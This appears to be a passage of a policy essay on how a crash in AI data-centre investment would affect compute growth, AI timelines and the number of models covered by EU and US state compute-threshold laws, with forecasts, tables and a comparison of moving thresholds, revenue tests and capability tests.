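The companies that will train models in 2027 already have much of the compute they will use, and many of the sites due to open that year are well under construction. The table extends the stock example to later years. In it, each chip lasts four years, and purchases either keep growing 2.5-fold a year or halve in 2027 and stay at that level.

| End of year | Stock on trend | Stock after the crash | Crash stock as share of trend |
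|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 100% |
| 2027 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 51% |
| 2028 | 63.4 | 15.0 | 24% |
| 2029 | 158.6 | 15.6 | 10% |
| 2030 | 396.5 | 12.5 | 3% |

The stock of chips keeps growing for three years after the crash and falls only when companies retire the large batch they bought in 2026. By then it is 3 per cent of what the trend implied. Hardly anybody expects purchases to grow 2.5-fold a year until 2030, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would widen in the same way.

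Even without a crash, retirements of old hardware eventually slow the growth of compute. The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* forecasts that compute will keep growing quickly until about 2032, when companies will be retiring old compute nearly as fast as they can produce new compute.

Algorithmic progress would also slow gradually. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, though their data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 37 times. If experimental compute stopped growing and each doubling of efficiency made further progress half as fast (β = 1 in their equation), algorithms would still become 2.3 times as efficient in the first year, 1.6 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. A model would therefore benefit from most of the usual progress if it were released a year after a crash, but not if it were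 released five years after.

Anyone forecasting that AI will gain an ability in the 2030s also has to assume that spending will keep growing from a level that is already hard to finance. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

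A crash in the buildout affects the later part of a timeline most. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of superhuman researchers by the end of 2027 might lower that by only a few points after a crash. But if they hadn't arrived by then, the wait would be longer, because developers would have to make the remaining progress with slower compute growth. A milestone that had been likely by 2030 if it missed 2027 could slip well into the 2030s.

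A crash could still affect 2027 through training budgets, which AI developers can cut at short notice. Owners of half-built data centres usually want to finish them, so if investors stopped funding the developers, those companies could train smaller models in 2027 even as the world's compute kept growing.

### Would cheap compute make up for it?

After a crash, owners of idle chips would rent them out cheaply, as fibre companies did with bandwidth. A developer could then afford more compute only if rents fell by a larger percentage than its budget. If rents halve but the budget falls by three quarters, the developer can afford half as much compute.

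Developers could also take over compute that other customers had given up. If the leading companies use a fifth of the world's AI compute and cheap rents let them raise that to three fifths, their compute triples without any new chips. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that equals about 14 months of growth. They can do this only once, and the gain lasts only until the chips need replacing.

The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a rough estimate of the net loss. It estimates that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of current ones, and suggests that a burst bubble might cut that to as little as a third. Compute on that path grows about threefold a year, so a threefold shortfall means a delay of about one year. This is a far milder effect than the table above shows, mainly because the comment assumes most of the buildout happens anyway.

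The cause of the crash matters as much as its size. If banks stop lending only to limit their exposure, customers may still be paying for AI. Developers would have revenue to spend on compute, but strong demand would keep it from being cheap. If the crash happens because customers are not paying, compute would be cheap, but developers would have lost their investors and much of their expected revenue. The cheap compute would most help buyers with other sources of money, such as a government or a hyperscaler with a profitable cloud business.

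## What a wrong buildout forecast does to compute thresholds

Governments also depend on compute forecasts when they decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union and three American states apply special rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. When legislators set a threshold, they are guessing how many developers will be able to afford to train a model above it in later years, which depends partly on the buildout.

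### The thresholds in late 2026

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as posing a systemic risk. Its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities are too limited, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

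The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The American states chose a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and requires safety incident reports and written risk management plans. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins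 Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, take effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028.

All three states wrote the compute threshold into statute. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power under its Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

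### How many models are above them

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in December 2023, when Epoch AI's database listed four models above that level. A year later it listed 24. *Recital 111* of the Act calls the figure an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept the threshold at 10^25.

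In April 2025 Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers would release above each threshold by 2028. They worked in three steps:

1. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year.
2. They allotted 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and to running models.
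3. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 per cent.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
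|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The newest entries date from about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 to 45 during that year, so a count of 33 is consistent with it, but the list can't be used to test their forecast for 2026. The count is also imprecise, because Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores when developers don't publish enough detail, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models are within 20 per cent of the threshold.

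Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is a weak test, because they had used the same years to set up the method. They also warn that their counts are not the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models are never released in Europe, and the Act may not cover video generators. But the EU may also regulate companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecast doesn't include those companies.

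### What the forecast assumes about investment

The 4.1-fold growth rate is a weighted average in which Kumar and Manning gave a quarter of the weight to the 6.3-fold annual growth they measured in training compute from 2017 to 2023, and three quarters to the 3.4-fold rate from the "AI 2027" compute forecast. The lower rate is the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's AI compute and a 1.5-fold annual rise in the share that goes to AI training, running models and related work. That rise depends on the leading developers building data centres aggressively and paying for them with tens of billions of dollars of revenue. Both rates therefore assume continued funding.

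An error in the growth rate changes the number of models above a threshold much less than it changes total compute. If the historical rate gets a tenth of the weight, growth is 3.7-fold a year and the 2028 median is 150 models above 10^25 FLOP. If it gets half, growth is 4.85-fold and the median is 195. The faster rate produces three times as much compute over four years but only 30 per cent more models.

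The reason is that developers spend most of the extra compute on making models bigger. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and roughly as many fall within each tenfold band below that. A simple approximation follows:

new models a year ≈ 15 × log10(largest training run ÷ threshold)

If the largest run uses 10^28 FLOP, about 30 new models a year are above 10^26. If it grows to 10^29, about 45 are.

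The growth rate has a larger effect on timing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so it takes 1.4 years to rise tenfold. If it grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold rise would take 2.5 years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would cross any threshold 2.9 years after the leader at the faster rate and five years after at the slower one. If regulators planned for the slower rate and compute grew at the faster one, that developer would cross the threshold about two years before they expected.

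### If the buildout beats the forecast

The world's AI compute has been growing faster than the 2.25-fold annual rate that Kumar and Manning borrowed. If that continues, more models will cross the thresholds sooner. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Kumar and Manning's median implies 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, and the top of their range implies 105, or almost three for each member of staff.

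Most of these models will be ordinary by 2028 standards but would have stood out in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 1.8 to 5.3 times more effective each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 would match one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP five years earlier, which is nearly four times the compute used to train the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra.

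The EU would then be regulating too many models if a model is dangerous only when it is ahead of everyone else's defences, because most models of 2028 would not be ahead of them. If the danger instead comes from what a model can do, the models of 2028 deserve at least as much attention as those the negotiators had in mind.

Better algorithms also let capable models stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, for example, is not among the 33 on Epoch AI's list.

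### If funding stops

After a funding crash, developers would still release models above the existing compute thresholds. The largest training run Epoch AI has been able to estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run stayed at that size, the approximation would give about 25 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP and 10 above 10^26. The true numbers would probably be lower, because some developers would close. But the stock of chips keeps growing for a while after purchases fall, so the remaining developers could still catch up with the leader.

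A threshold set above the largest training run so far is much more vulnerable to a wrong forecast. For example, legislators who expect the boom to last might raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP to keep the number of regulated models small. If the largest run then stays at 5 × 10^26, the law will apply to no new models.

Epoch AI's 2025 report includes a conservative scenario in which investment levels off. In that scenario, it projects that the largest group of chips used for training will cost $30 billion in 2030 and that 61 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by then. The projections rise to $200 billion and 235 models in the median scenario, and to $1 trillion and 528 models in the aggressive one. Investment accounts for only part of the difference in model counts, because the scenarios also differ in how many models developers release and how many companies keep up with the leader.

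Epoch AI first estimated the median investment at about $300 billion, then lowered the estimate because training all the projected models would have taken too much power. Its near-term forecast is still close to Kumar and Manning's, with about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 compared with 24 in theirs. But both forecasts start from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement adds little evidence.

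### If a crash makes compute cheap

An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that run costs $167 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $17 million. If a crash cut rents by three quarters, the two runs would cost $42 million and $4 million.

Smaller developers crossed the EU's threshold before any crash. Epoch AI's list includes models from Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Cheaper chips would let more developers cross the threshold, though fewer than lower rents alone would allow, because many developers would also lose their investors in a crash.

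Spreading compute across more developers could increase the number of regulated models even if total compute fell. In an example from Kumar and Manning, about five models fit into each tenfold band of compute when the largest model takes half of all training compute, and about 56 fit when it takes a twentieth.

Suppose the largest model uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP, half of the total. With five models in each tenfold band of compute, about eight are above 10^26 FLOP. A crash then halves the total, and low rental prices spread it so widely that the largest model uses only a twentieth of it, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With 56 models in each band, about 17 are above 10^26. The number of regulated models has doubled, even though the largest run is a twentieth of its former size. Real markets would change less abruptly, but a forecaster who watches only total compute would expect the number of regulated models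 to fall.

The states would handle newcomers more easily than the EU. A newcomer above 10^26 FLOP would have only basic duties under California law until its revenue passed $500 million, while crossing the EU's threshold brings the full set of duties whatever the company's size.

### More compute for running models

Developers are using a larger share of their compute to serve customers, so the size of the buildout is now a weaker guide to how much compute goes into training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

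Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all three divided their compute as OpenAI did, their final training runs used at most about 7 per cent of the world total. Builders could add or cancel many data centres without changing the size of those runs.

Kumar and Manning tested a much larger share of compute going to training, 90 per cent in 2025 and 70 per cent from 2026. Their median forecasts for 2028 rose from 165 to 221 models above 10^25 FLOP and from 81 to 105 above 10^26. As with a higher growth rate, the extra compute goes mostly into bigger models.

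Compute used to run a model can also make it more capable. Epoch AI couldn't infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores, because o1 uses extra compute while it works out an answer. That extra compute doesn't count towards a threshold, but the EU does count compute used for running a model to write training text for another. A regulator therefore can't tell how close a company's next model is to the threshold from the company's chips, or even from how it divides them between training and other uses.

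### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A regulator could define the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning suggest, for example, that for the next three months the rules could apply to any new model within a factor of ten of the largest. Their median forecast for such a rule is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. The forecast stays steady because the threshold rises with the largest model, so regulators could plan their staffing without forecasting the buildout.

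The drawback is that models leave the category as they become common. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a new model as big as today's largest will fall outside the rule in 1.4 years. It will be no safer than today's, and more companies will be able to make one. A slower buildout would keep models of that size under the rule for 2.5 years, so an error in the buildout forecast would still change how long the rule covered models with a given ability.

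Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. Ranking models by training compute has the same problem. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten at release. That works for a database, but a law using this definition would not cover the eleventh model, even if it were nearly as large as the tenth.

A fixed threshold is easier for developers to plan around. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Act expects providers to know before they finish training that they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take so much planning. With a moving threshold, a developer could avoid the rules by waiting for a rival to release a bigger model.

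### Reviews, revenue and capability tests

Scheduled reviews leave the threshold fixed between changes. California reviews its threshold every year, but the legislature may take two years to act on a recommendation, and at fivefold annual growth the largest run would by then be 25 times bigger. Reviewers who raise the threshold in line with a recent trend also risk a continuation error, as in the 10^27 FLOP example. They could avoid this by raising the threshold only after enough models have crossed it, but regulators would then be overloaded for a while.

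New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train its biggest models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. The law's coverage now depends on demand for AI, which investors have often misjudged. A revenue test spares small companies, but a company that raises billions from investors and trains a very large model before it has many customers also escapes the heaviest duties.

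The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company growing as fast as Anthropic could go from $100 million to nearly $1.5 billion within a year before those duties applied. In a crash, a developer's revenue could fall below $500 million while people still used its models. The original New York law also covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. California's law has no such provision, according to JD Supra.

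Capability tests are the most direct measure of what legislators care about, and they are the only remedy here that doesn't depend on compute or money. But a regulator can run them only once there is a model to test, whereas a developer can work out its training compute in advance. The EU also has few people with the skills to run the tests.

Kumar and Manning cite the argument that compute works best as a first filter, because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks ability. The EU's law allows this, since providers above the threshold can use evidence of a model's capabilities to argue for an exemption. For a first filter, a threshold that is too low does less harm than one that is too high. If the buildout exceeds the forecast, regulators have to spend time and money processing many exemption requests. If they raise the threshold and the buildout stalls, developers of capable models below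 it have no duty to report them, and regulators may not find out what those models can do.
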